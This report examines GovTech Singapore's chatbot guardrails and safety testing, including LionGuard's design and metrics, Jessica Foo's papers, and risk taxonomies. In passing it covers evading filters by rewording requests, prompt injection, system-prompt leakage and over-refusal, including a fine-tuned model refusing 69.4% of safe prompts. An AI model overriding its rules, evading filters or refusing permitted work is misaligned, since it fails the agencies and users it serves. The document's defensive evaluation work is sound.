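# Jessica Foo and GovTech Singapore's guardrails and safety testing for government AI

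## Who Jessica Foo is and what a guardrail does

Jessica Foo works on responsible AI at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Public agencies there are building chatbots on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate more of it. These models can insult people, invent rules or give medical advice that no official would approve. To address these problems, Foo and colleagues work on guardrails and safety testing. A guardrail is a component separate from the model that checks the text going in or coming out. Safety testing means sending an application prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers and counting how often it gives them.

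LionGuard, a guardrail Foo first built with Shaun Khoo, scores how likely a text is to be unsafe by Singaporean standards. It covers text in Singlish, the local English-based creole with Chinese, Malay and Tamil elements.

### Foo's role and published work

GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) introduces Foo, by first name only, as the person who leads Responsible AI at the agency. Khoo (2026) calls himself the Responsible AI team's technical lead on his own website, but he gives his title as technical co-lead in *Work Experience*. Lorong AI's *The One About Agents and Guardrails*, an event page for a joint talk, lists both as the team's technical leads, so they probably share the job. According to the same page, Foo studied economics, statistics and engineering, and earlier built computer vision platforms and a mobile application for GovTech.

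Foo is an author of at least five papers. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) presented the classifier, with equal credit to each author, and later appeared in the industry track of COLING 2025, a computational linguistics conference. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) describes a test of whether a chatbot declines to answer when its documents do not contain the answer. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) covers AI agents, which take actions such as running code or making payments, and presents a method organisations can use to trace risks to what an agent can do.

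Foo is the last of six authors on the other two papers. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) covers the safety testing of whole applications, and *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make a language model itself safer in Singlish. Other people at GovTech did much of the related work. For example, Foo is not an author of *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which presents the classifier's successor.

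Foo also gave an interview to GovTech Decoded, the agency's video series, on 10 November 2025. In a GovTech article published later that month, Foo starts to say that following principles such as safety and fairness makes responsible use "guaranteed", then corrects this to "more assured", which is more accurate because guardrails can't guarantee responsible use.

This report does not draw on the GovTech team's Medium posts. The agency's Responsible AI Playbook, a guide for public officers, has a page on guardrails adapted from an earlier blog post. The page has no named author, so this report attributes its ideas to GovTech.

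### One message through a chatbot

In the playbook, GovTech describes guardrails as mechanisms that make an application more likely to behave as intended, and uses the term only for components outside the model. Its example is a chatbot that should explain healthcare financing schemes to the public but not give medical advice.

A user might write that their mother needs a knee operation, and ask which scheme would help pay for it and whether she should have it at all. The application sends this text to an input guardrail before the model receives it. The guardrail can be a simple list of banned words, but most modern ones use machine learning to respond to the meaning of the text as well as its words. The guardrail returns a set of scores.

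GovTech's *Quick Start* (2024) gives an example of such scores for the message "repeat water non-stop". LionGuard returned zero for every kind of unsafe content, so a content filter alone would have let the message through. PromptGuard, which checks for attempts to get round a model's rules, returned 0.98, and a filter for off-topic requests returned 0.29.

The people who run the chatbot have to write a rule for what happens at each score. GovTech's example rule logs the message if the score is 0.33 or less, warns the user if it is between 0.34 and 0.66, and blocks the message if it is 0.67 or more. This rule would block the request about water. The knee question, which is polite and mostly about healthcare costs, would probably pass.

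The application now gives the model the question, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and perhaps some passages from official documents. The model drafts a reply, which might name the right scheme but add that surgery is usually a good idea at her age. An output guardrail checks the draft before anyone reads it. This second check matters because the fault is in the draft rather than the question. If a filter flags the draft, the application can withhold it and send a standard refusal. Otherwise, the application sends the draft.

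LionGuard would be the wrong filter for this fault, because bad medical advice in a friendly tone fits none of its seven categories: hateful, harassing, sexual, toxic and violent content, encouragement of self-harm, and encouragement of public harm. Goh and colleagues describe a similar gap with a refund chatbot that answers a message about self-harm kindly and safely. A general moderation classifier would not flag the reply, but the organisation may have wanted the chatbot to refuse the subject altogether. An agency therefore has to decide what its chatbot must not do before it can pick the filters.

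### Why the guardrail sits outside the model

Language models already come with some safety training. Developers typically collect human judgements of a model's answers and adjust the model towards the answers people prefer, so that it tends to refuse harmful requests. Lim and colleagues worked on this kind of safety, which is built into the model, and their results give some idea of what it can achieve.

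They took SEA-Lion, a model for Southeast Asian languages, and trained it further on 25,000 examples, half with safe prompts and half with unsafe ones. They then tested it on 12,500 unsafe Singlish prompts and the same number of safe ones, using LionGuard to score the replies for toxicity. Before the extra training, the model gave toxic replies to 50.5% of the unsafe prompts and refused 9.3% of them. With the best-balanced combination of methods, it gave toxic replies to 8.7% and refused 99.6%, while refusing only 1% of the safe prompts. The abstract reports a 99% fall in toxicity, but the toxicity figures show a fall of about 83%; 99% is closer to the refusal rate. At least 8% of the replies to unsafe prompts counted as both refusals and toxic, so either some refusals repeated the offensive words or one of the automatic scorers was wrong.

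One training method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs covered only unsafe prompts, and the better answer was always a refusal. Used on its own, the method produced a model that also refused 69.4% of the safe prompts.

So safety training can work, but it improves only the model that received it. An agency that switches to a newer model has to check everything again and may have to repeat the training. The company behind a model may also change it without the agency's involvement. A guardrail works on plain text, regardless of which model wrote it. GovTech gives this as a main reason for keeping the guardrail separate from the model, since a team can then test each on its own and replace either without rebuilding the other.

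The same model can behave differently as developers build around it. Goh and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on harmless data, adding document retrieval and making small edits to the system prompt each made models less safe. A separate filter can make mistakes too, but none of those changes alters how it scores a given text.

### What each type looks for

The playbook lists seven types of guardrail. Some check only the user's messages or only the model's replies, because the problem they catch occurs only there. For example, a guardrail that stops a chatbot from leaking its instructions needs to check only the replies.

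| Type | What it looks for | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | Hateful, sexual, violent or otherwise harmful text | Input and output |
| Prompt injection | Attempts to override the application's rules | Input |
| Personal data | Names, addresses, phone numbers and the like | Input and output |
| Off-topic requests | Requests outside the application's purpose | Input, in GovTech's own filter |
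| System-prompt leakage | Replies that expose the developer's instructions | Output |
| Hallucination | Statements that the source material does not support | Output |
| Relevance | Replies that do not address the question | Output |

The input check for personal data protects both the user and the agency. Many applications send their text to a model that an outside company runs, and GovTech's *Overview of Guardrails* advises against passing on anything that identifies a person. GovTech's own service for this, Cloak, looks for details such as local names and addresses.

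PromptGuard, the filter against prompt injection, is tiny for a language model, with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Such filters learn from known attacks, and GovTech acknowledges that new attacks may get past them. It also suggests limiting what users can enter, for instance by replacing a free text box with fixed fields.

Off-topic filtering is difficult because a question about knee surgery can be on topic for one chatbot and off topic for another. GovTech says general-purpose classifiers rejected too many valid questions. Commercial services require each customer to define the forbidden topics or supply examples. GovTech's filter instead compares the user's message with the system prompt, which already describes what the chatbot is for, so it can serve a new application without retraining. The playbook also counts off-topic content in replies as a risk,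 though GovTech lists this filter as an input guardrail in Sentinel, its shared guardrail service. Gabriel Chua, Shing Yee Chan and Khoo wrote the research paper on the filter.

Simpler methods can detect system-prompt leakage by measuring how many words the reply shares with the system prompt, or how close the two are in meaning. A leak can reveal sensitive information, and users who know the prompt's rules can get around them more easily.

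Hallucination is harder to filter because a false statement about an insurance scheme can look exactly like a true one. A filter has to compare the reply with the documents it is based on. GovTech names several ways to do this but marks its guidance on hallucination and relevance as still under development. It also lists hallucination among the risks Sentinel covers, but the list of filters on the same page includes none for it.

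Foo's own research on hallucination focuses on how to test for it. Foo and colleagues break a set of documents into single facts and have a language model write one question and answer for each. They discard questions that overlap, so that in principle only one fact can answer each question. Then they remove that fact, ask the question and check whether the chatbot declines to answer. They count even a correct answer as a failure, because the chatbot must have relied on what the model learned in training, and nobody knows which parts of that are reliable. They applied the method to 331 questions on Singapore policy, covering immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. Only 29 of the questions concern health insurance, too few to show much about that subject alone.

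### False alarms and misses

Any guardrail makes two kinds of mistake, flagging harmless text (a false positive) and letting unsafe text through (a false negative). For example, if a guardrail checks 1,000 messages, 50 of which are unsafe, and flags 60, of which 40 are unsafe, it has produced 20 false positives and 10 false negatives.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the guardrail flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%.

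Precision and recall don't mean much without each other. While building LionGuard, Foo and Khoo tried four language models as labellers on 200 difficult texts, 143 of them unsafe. They dropped Llama 2, which called nearly everything unsafe. Its recall was a perfect 1, but its precision was 0.730, meaning it wrongly flagged about 53 of the 57 safe texts. Claude 2 reached a precision of 0.967 on the same task.

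Plain accuracy, the share of all texts that a guardrail gets right, is even more misleading. In the example of 1,000 messages, a filter that never flagged anything would be right 950 times, so it would be 95% accurate without stopping a single unsafe message. This is why GovTech is mistaken to argue that if a guardrail detects indecent language with 95% accuracy, the whole system is at least 95% safe. The argument holds only if accuracy is replaced with recall, and then only for texts like those in the test.

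Precision also depends on how common unsafe messages are. Suppose only 5 of the 1,000 messages are unsafe and the guardrail's error rates stay the same. It will catch 4 of them and flag about 21 harmless ones, so its precision drops from 67% to 16%. A guardrail that did well on a test with many abusive messages can therefore annoy many people on a public service where most users are polite.

GovTech advises favouring precision in each filter and stacking several, so that one catches what another misses. If two filters each catch 80% of unsafe texts and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%. That condition is hard to meet, because two filters trained mainly on American English may well miss the same Singlish slur. The false alarms from each filter also add up.

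The other adjustment is the threshold, the score at which the application acts. A lower threshold catches more unsafe text but also stops more harmless text. GovTech suggests favouring recall in healthcare, where a miss can hurt someone, and precision in customer service, where false alarms drive users away. A chatbot on healthcare financing combines healthcare and customer service, so its team might reasonably set a strict threshold for medical advice and a looser one for rudeness. This is possible only if the guardrail scores the two separately.

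## How LionGuard trades accuracy against speed and cost

LionGuard gives each text an overall score for being unsafe and a separate score for each of seven categories. A large language model could do the same job, but an agency would have to pay for a call on every message and wait for the answer. Foo and Khoo therefore used large models only once, to label a set of examples, and trained a much smaller classifier on those labels.

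### From forum comments to a classifier

Foo and Khoo collected about 8.9 million comments from 2020 to 2023. The comments came from HardwareZone, a Singaporean forum notorious for misogynistic and xenophobic posts, and from three Singapore sections of Reddit. Few were unsafe, partly because forum moderators often remove the worst ones. Foo and Khoo therefore drew 69,000 texts from threads that covered controversial topics or contained offensive words, and another 69,000 from everything else.

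Three language models, GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 2.0 and PaLM 2, then labelled all 138,000 texts. The prompt included explanations of local slang and some labelled Singlish examples. It also included instructions to give a reason with each label and to label a text as toxic if there was a 50% chance that it was.

The models often disagreed, so Foo and Khoo compared two rules for combining their answers, using the 200 difficult texts that their own team had labelled. They measured each rule by its F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

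F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. Requiring all three models to agree gave an F1 of 0.983, while a majority vote gave 0.916. They chose unanimity because they wanted accurate labels more than they wanted a lot of them. The agreement rate was only 61%, against 83% for the majority vote. (It isn't clear what the 83% measures, since three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority.)

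The F1 score of 0.983 covers only the texts on which the models agreed, about 122 of the 200 at 61% agreement. The other 78 were probably the hardest to label, so leaving them out probably raised the score. The training data also excludes texts on which the models disagreed. That left 99,597 texts, 72% of the total, to train the classifier for unsafe text in general.

The classifier has two parts. An embedding model, BGE Large, turns each text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A ridge classifier then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training chooses the weights that minimise

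Σ(label − score)² + α × Σ(weight)²

The first sum penalises wrong scores. The second penalises large weights, which stops the classifier from relying too heavily on quirks of the training texts.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Foo and Khoo's main measure is PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that ranks texts at random scores about the share of texts that are unsafe, here between 6% and 8%. PR-AUC suits rare events and doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

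LionGuard scored 0.819 at detecting unsafe text in general, compared with 0.675 for OpenAI's Moderation API, 0.588 for Jigsaw's Perspective API and 0.459 for Meta's LlamaGuard. The choice of embedding model affected LionGuard's score more than the choice of classifier. With BGE Large as the embedding model, replacing the ridge classifier with a more complex one did not improve the score (XGBoost scored 0.816 and a neural network 0.792). But when Foo and Khoo kept the ridge classifier and replaced BGE Large with the slightly bigger BERT Large, the score fell to 0.183.

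The abstract gives gains of at least 14% overall and up to 51% for single categories, measured in percentage points. The overall gain is the difference between 0.819 and 0.675, which is 0.144, or 21% in relative terms. The 51% seems to come from the violent category, where LionGuard scored 0.514 and LlamaGuard 0.005.

That category result is doubtful. Foo and Khoo report a precision of 1.3% and a recall of 4.2% on violent texts at the threshold they recommend for the best F1. A classifier with a PR-AUC of 0.514 should have a far better threshold, so the two results are inconsistent. The hateful, sexual, self-harm and public harm categories have the same problem. All of these categories were rare, with only 153 violent texts and 82 self-harm texts in the dataset. The toxic category had 7,295 examples, and its results are consistent. The first LionGuard was therefore mainly a good detector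 of rude and abusive Singlish, and there is little evidence that it detected the rarer harms well.

Even LionGuard's 0.819 partly reflects how well it imitates the models that labelled its training data. The same three models, given the same prompt, also labelled the test data, so LionGuard, unlike the systems it was compared with, got credit for reproducing their mistakes.

Foo and Khoo checked the labels against human judgments. They hired 95 workers living in Singapore to label 11,997 of the texts, with three workers on each. All three agreed on whether a text was unsafe only 52.9% of the time. The workers and the models were each unanimous on 3,332 texts, or 28% of the sample, and the two groups gave the same answer for 94.1% of those. This rules out wildly wrong labels, but not much more. The comparison again leaves out the contested texts, and because most texts in the sample were safe,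 a labeller that called everything safe might have come close to the same accuracy.

LionGuard's large lead on forum comments did not carry over to a smaller test on text written by a language model, which is closer to how a chatbot would use LionGuard. Foo and Khoo told Llama 3-8B, a small language model, to agree with forum comments in the same Singlish style, and their team labelled 200 of its replies by hand. OpenAI's classifier scored a PR-AUC of 0.62 and LionGuard 0.60, effectively a tie on so few texts. Half of the 200 were replies that LionGuard had flagged, but only 50 of the 200 were unsafe, so at least half of LionGuard's 100 flags were false alarms.

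### The price of a check

Foo and Khoo also timed and priced LionGuard against the three models that had labelled its data, using one unsafe text.

| Model | Seconds per check | US dollars per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard, on an ordinary processor | 2.34 | 0.39 |
| PaLM 2 | 2.46 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.51 | 1.92 |
| Claude 2.0 | 3.76 | 11.73 |

The LionGuard paper describes the classifier as 97% cheaper than the three language models combined and 38% faster than the slowest. Both figures are right, but hardly anyone would run all three models on every message, and Claude 2.0 accounts for 85% of the combined cost. PaLM 2 alone cost less than half as much as LionGuard and took only 0.12 seconds longer. A better argument for LionGuard would be that it is more accurate than PaLM 2 at a similar price, but that would require testing both on the same human-labelled texts.

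The prices are also out of date. All three language models are from 2023, and newer ones have replaced them. An agency can now also choose among open models built for moderation, some of them small. One version of Qwen3Guard, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), has 0.6 billion parameters, less than twice as many as BGE Large. An agency therefore can't use the 97% figure to estimate what it would save today.

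If a chatbot checked both the question and the reply at 2.34 seconds each, the user would wait almost five seconds longer.

### Turning a score into a decision

LionGuard's raw score is not a probability. It can be negative, and some recommended thresholds are above 1. An agency that wants to treat a score of 0.5 as a 50% chance that a text is unsafe needs calibrated scores, where about half of the texts scored 0.5 are unsafe.

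Foo and Khoo tried two ways of converting raw scores into probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a stepped line that never goes down. They compared the two methods by Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), where lower is better. Isotonic regression scored 0.0683 and Platt scaling 0.0687. Neither score is impressive, because giving every text a probability equal to the share of unsafe texts would score about 0.056 if that share were 6% of the test texts, and 0.077 if it were 8.4%, as it is among texts with unanimous labels.

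Calibration failed for most of the single categories because they had so few unsafe examples. Foo and Khoo instead offered three thresholds for each category, which maximise the F2, F1 and F0.5 scores. The general formula is

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

A β of 2 puts more weight on recall, and a β of 0.5 puts more on precision. For the toxic category, the choice makes a real difference:

| Threshold | Raw score | Precision | Recall |
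|---|---|---|---|
| Best F2 | −0.089 | 58.5% | 86.1% |
| Best F1 | 0.136 | 78.9% | 72.1% |
| Best F0.5 | 0.327 | 89.7% | 58.6% |

GovTech's example rule for logging, warning and blocking would work badly on these raw scores because it would block only texts scoring 0.67 or more, leaving over 40% of toxic texts unblocked. A team could instead use the three thresholds, logging messages that score above −0.089, warning the user above 0.136 and blocking messages above 0.327.

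The warning band is useful only if doubtful texts get middling scores. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three other moderation models, using texts that human labellers had found ambiguous. The models tended to score these texts as clearly safe or clearly harmful. Two of the three also reached their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. An agency should therefore set its bands by testing them on its own messages.

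### What a second guardrail adds

GovTech advises stacking guardrails. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe. One guardrail with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 80 of the unsafe messages and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

If a system adds a second guardrail that is just as good and blocks anything either one flags, the two catch 96 unsafe messages and wrongly flag about 197 harmless ones, assuming their errors are independent. That is 16 more catches and 98 more false alarms than with one guardrail.

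If two guardrails each miss unsafe messages at rate q, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss an unsafe message is q² + ρq(1 − q). The correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The same formula applies to false alarms, with q as the false alarm rate of each guardrail.

| Guardrails | Unsafe messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
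| One | 80 | 99 |
| Two, independent errors | 96 | 197 |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 88 | 148 |
| Two, identical errors | 80 | 99 |
| Two, same misses but independent false alarms | 80 | 197 |

The last row is the worst outcome, because the agency would annoy twice as many people without catching anything extra. Two filters that miss the same harmful Singlish could easily produce this result.

Pairing LionGuard with a general filter makes sense because the two seem to make different mistakes. Foo and Khoo list six unsafe texts. LionGuard caught the three that relied on local slang and missed the three with ordinary English insults or sexual terms, but at least one general classifier caught each of those. Six hand-picked texts aren't enough to tell how often the errors coincide in practice. Foo and Khoo's own deployment combined LionGuard with filters for prompt injection and irrelevant topics.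 These cover more kinds of problem, but they don't provide a second check for insults.

A guardrail that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate on these 10,000 messages, so GovTech's 95% claim can hold only for recall. Even then, it holds only if the messages resemble those in the test, and messages from persistent users don't. If someone keeps rewording a request and each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, they have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

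### LionGuard 2

Tan and colleagues at GovTech and the Singapore University of Technology and Design rebuilt the classifier in 2025 as LionGuard 2, which covers English, Chinese, Malay and, partially, Tamil. It has replaced the first version on AI Guardian, the government's platform for such tools.

The design still pairs an embedding model with a small classifier. The embeddings now come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, so each check depends on an outside company. A neural network with 0.85 million parameters turns the embeddings into scores for six categories, plus one for unsafe text in general. Four of the categories have two levels of severity, with discriminatory remarks as the milder level and hate speech as the more severe one in one category. The probability of the more severe level can't exceed that of the milder one.

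This version is faster. The embedding step handles about 250 tokens (word pieces) a second, and the classifier adds almost no delay. A message of 100 tokens would therefore take about 0.4 seconds. (Tan and colleagues put the whole system at 300 tokens a second, which can't be right if the embedding step is slower than that.)

The team also trained a pilot version of their design and a much larger model, LlamaGuard 3 with 8 billion parameters, on the same Singlish data. The large model scored an F1 of 89.8% on an outside set of Singlish texts, against 85.8% for the small one, but the small one did slightly better on the team's own test set. The large model took 16 hours to train on a specialised chip, while the small one took a minute on an ordinary processor. Quick retraining is probably more useful than the extra four points to a team that has to keep up with new slang.

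Using local data mattered more than using a lot of data. The final training set had only 26,207 texts. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for public English datasets alone and 81.5% for the two together. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil made the classifier much worse at Tamil, perhaps because the translations lost the offensive meaning.

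LionGuard 2 scored an F1 of 88.1% on Singlish, compared with 58.4% for the first version. Thian reported in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* that it matched or beat 16 other systems, but the paper compares it with six, plus the first LionGuard, on 17 datasets.

### Tests against newer models

The Singlish figures come from RabakBench, a test set that Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lost in Localization*. It contains 1,341 Singlish texts, each with a Chinese, Malay and Tamil translation. All four of its authors also built LionGuard 2, and the same three language models labelled both the test set and LionGuard 2's training data, which may favour LionGuard 2. The comparison also disadvantages the first LionGuard, because the team generated some of the texts to fool it and four rival systems.

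Chua and colleagues tested 13 guardrails but not LionGuard 2. Adding its results from Tan and colleagues gives this comparison of F1 scores, in per cent:

| Guardrail | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
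| Flagging every text | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

LionGuard 2 does clearly better than the two newer models on Singlish and clearly worse on Tamil. The last row is the calculated score for a filter that flags everything, which would beat all three guardrails on average because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe. RabakBench can show that a guardrail misses local insults, but F1 on a set with so many unsafe texts measures false alarms very poorly, and these matter most on a public service where nearly every message is harmless.

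Outside tests fill part of this gap. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) compared LionGuard 2 with other moderation models, including their own. On English prompts about Singaporean topics, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.6%, the best result apart from their own models, compared with 86.5% for Qwen3Guard 8B. But LionGuard 2 wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts, while Qwen3Guard flagged none. At that rate, LionGuard 2 would raise about 475 false alarms in the example of 10,000 messages. Qwen3Guard also had the higher PR-AUC, so LionGuard 2's lead in F1 is due more to its threshold than to how well it separates safe prompts from unsafe ones.

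LionGuard 2 wrongly flagged 46.2% of safe general English prompts, compared with 20.7% for Qwen3Guard and 5.2% for OpenAI's classifier. The prompts came from existing safety test sets, where harmless requests often resemble harmful ones, so LionGuard 2 would probably wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary questions to an agency. It also did worse than Qwen3Guard at checking general English replies, with a PR-AUC of 73.9% compared with 91.3% in the earlier *SEA-SafeguardBench* tests. A likely reason is that forum comments make up 78% of LionGuard 2's training data, and people write differently to a chatbot than to each other.

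Qwen3Guard is still a strong rival. In a November 2026 comparison, *Exstill* (2026) ranked it above gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 4 on general safety tests. GovTech has also released LionGuard 2.1 and a smaller version, LionGuard 2-lite, but these tests cover only LionGuard 2.

Tamil remains LionGuard 2's weakest language. On prompts that Tamil speakers wrote about Singaporean topics, it had an F1 of 44.4% and wrongly flagged 23.3% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 79.8% and wrongly flagged 0.5%, so an agency that serves many Tamil speakers would do better with Qwen3Guard for Tamil messages.

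## Choosing which risks matter and testing for them

In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh and colleagues first write a safety risk taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harmful output an organisation wants to prevent, and then test applications against it.

### Why test the whole application

Most public safety tests examine a language model on its own. SafetyBench, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions, unlike the questions people usually ask a chatbot. HarmBench, another test, acknowledges that filters around a model matter but leaves them out. A government chatbot has a system prompt, a set of documents and usually guardrails, any of which can change its answers.

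The system prompt alone can greatly change how often a model refuses unsuitable questions. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tested several models on 299 questions unsuitable for children. GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of them when the system prompt said only that it was a teaching assistant for children, and 97.0% when the prompt told it to help 12-year-olds with maths and ignore anything irrelevant.

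Documents can instead make models less safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five open models 346 harmful questions. Depending on the model, they gave the correct harmful answer to between 6% and 26% of the questions without documents, and to between 41% and 91% when they also received a Wikipedia article containing the answer. Qwen 2.5 was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe with the article, so an agency can't assume that the safest model on a public ranking will be the safest in its own application.

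The effect is probably smaller for most agencies because their documents don't explain how to build weapons. Articles that covered the same topic but didn't contain the answer made some models less safe, while others stayed about the same or became safer. Irrelevant articles made all five models safer.

A test of the model alone also leaves out the guardrails, so it can make the application look less safe than it is.

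### Two lists of risks

LionGuard's seven categories come largely from commercial products. Foo and Khoo compared the categories used by OpenAI's Moderation API, Jigsaw's Perspective API and Meta's LlamaGuard, and took account of Singapore's Code of Internet Practice and Code of Practice for Online Safety. None of the three products covered all seven categories. Only Perspective had an equivalent of "toxic" (rude, disrespectful or profane text), and only LlamaGuard had one for "public harm" (encouragement of vice and organised crime).

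Some of the categories are hard to tell apart. Abuse aimed at a race or religion is classed as hateful, while the same abuse aimed at chess players is classed as harassment. Harassment also includes text that would cause its target mental suffering for more than an hour, and a labeller can hardly judge that from a forum comment.

These categories suit a filter for abusive text, but a chatbot can embarrass a government while remaining perfectly polite. For their tests of government chatbots, Goh and colleagues therefore used three broad categories:

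| Category | What it covers | Why it matters to a government |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable content | Hateful text, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct | It can distress people and damage the agency's reputation |
| Specialised advice | Legal, financial and medical matters | People may trust a government chatbot and come to physical or financial harm by following unqualified advice |
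| Political content | Domestic politics, geopolitics, and policies on race and religion | It can make the public service look biased |

The first category roughly matches LionGuard's seven categories combined. The other two have no equivalent in LionGuard. Litmus, GovTech's shared testing service, has since adopted all three and added security tests, according to GovTech's *How it works*.

An agency shouldn't run every test on every chatbot. Goh and colleagues give the example of a biology tutor, which shouldn't be given the medical-advice test because teachers expect it to discuss medical content. If the test counts only refusals as safe, the tutor would lose marks for correctly explaining how antihistamines work.

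Skipping the test leaves a gap, since a student might also ask the tutor whether they can take two medicines together. A test limited to requests for personal medical advice would catch this without failing the tutor for teaching biology. The healthcare-financing chatbot needs such a test too, because the taxonomy's definition of medical content includes access to healthcare, and a strict judge could mark even a correct answer about a subsidy as a failure.

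### The rules behind the government list

Goh and colleagues advise organisations to start with general lists of AI risks and then ask which matter in their work. A maker of aircraft parts may not worry about hateful text, but a wrong technical answer could be dangerous. A company that offers a virtual companion might accept some factual mistakes but no hateful remarks. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff should review the list, because each group is likely to notice different gaps.

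The next rule is to split a category only if the organisation would respond differently to each part. Hateful content has two levels because the organisation might warn a user for a discriminatory remark but ban them for a call for violence. The taxonomy doesn't apply this rule everywhere. Its level for illegal activities includes a request for a supplier of drug-laced vapes, and it has no separate place for bomb-making instructions, which would surely call for a different response.

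Definitions should also follow the law where possible. The taxonomy takes its protected characteristics, such as age, nationality, sex and marital status, from Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act. This gives testers a standard they can defend, but it also means the taxonomy leaves out characteristics that the law omits. LionGuard's definition of hateful content includes sexual orientation and caste, but under the later taxonomy, abuse of a group that the law doesn't protect counts only as an insult.

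The most debatable rule is to prioritize concrete, present-day harms over abstract concerns such as existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Goh and colleagues accept that existential risk matters for long-term governance but say it offers little practical guidance today.

There is a good case for this. A team can ask its chatbot which medicines to combine, see a bad answer and fix it the same week, but no similar prompt would show whether humans will lose control of AI. A chatbot that only answers questions about subsidies also has few ways to contribute to such a loss of control. The companies that train the models can examine and change them, so they are better placed to test for dangerous abilities.

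The objection to the rule is that teams tend to manage what they measure. They won't write test prompts for a harm missing from the taxonomy or score it, however severe it would be. The rule also depends on applications staying simple. GovTech warns that AI agents are more prone to errors and misuse than simpler tools, and it covers their risks in a separate framework. A team can gradually add features to a chatbot until it becomes an agent, while still testing it against the old list of risks.

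The rule is reasonable for a chatbot that only produces text, as long as somebody else is responsible for the larger risks. A team should review its list whenever it gives the application a new ability.

### From prompts to a safety score

Testers begin by writing prompts. Goh and colleagues recommend aiming each prompt at one risk, so that a failure is easy to interpret, and avoiding ambiguous wording. "How to beat someone" is a poor test for violence because it could be about winning a competition. The prompts should include questions, instructions and statements, use Singlish and local references, and range from blunt to subtle.

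A program then sends each prompt to the application and records the reply. It treats the application as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so the same test works on any chatbot, however its developers built it. But the results don't show which part of the application prevented a failure. If a guardrail compensates for a weak model, the team may discover the weakness only when it loosens the guardrail.

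A judge, usually another program, then labels each reply safe or unsafe. The safety score is

safety score = safe replies / prompts sent

An application that gives 1,520 safe replies to 1,600 prompts scores 95%. Teams can also calculate a score for each category, which is more useful for deciding what to fix.

Goh and colleagues tried the method on two public-facing chatbots before release. They wrote 1,600 basic prompts and rewrote them to be harder to refuse, producing 33,600 intermediate prompts, or an average of 21 for each basic one. The intermediate prompts test how well a chatbot handles requests that are harder to refuse, but they add few new subjects. A team should report the two scores separately, because a combined score can hide how well a chatbot handles ordinary misuse. A chatbot that handled 99% of the basic prompts and 80% of the intermediate ones would score 81% overall.

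The paper doesn't publish either chatbot's score, even in its appendices, which contain the taxonomy, advice on writing prompts and methods for detecting refusals. Goh and colleagues report that the tests exposed risks early, helped developers make the chatbots more robust and increased confidence in them. Without scores from before and after the changes, readers outside GovTech can't tell how much the chatbots improved.

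### When refusal is a poor guide to safety

Because it is hard to define exactly what makes a free-text answer safe, Goh and colleagues use refusal, which is fairly easy to detect, as a practical stand-in. Checking for refusals also catches polite answers on forbidden subjects, which a moderation classifier would let through.

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". Trained classifiers can recognise more varied wording but may miss the way a particular chatbot declines. In the pilot, a language model given instructions for judging the replies worked best because the two chatbots answered so differently.

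A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Testers of another public-facing chatbot in Singapore treated over-refusal as a separate risk, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025). They defined it as declining a relevant question that the chatbot has the information to answer. An agency can measure over-refusal by adding harmless prompts to the test and counting how many the chatbot refuses.

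Refusal can also be the wrong response to a harmful or worrying message. In one of the taxonomy's examples, a person hints that it might be better if they were gone. A chatbot that said only that it couldn't help would pass a refusal test, while one that answered kindly and urged the person to call a helpline might fail, depending on the judge's instructions.

The reason a model refuses a harmful question also matters. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish between a model that refuses because the question is harmful and one that refuses because it can't find the answer in its documents. The second may look equally safe, but it could answer the question if someone adds a document that contains the answer.

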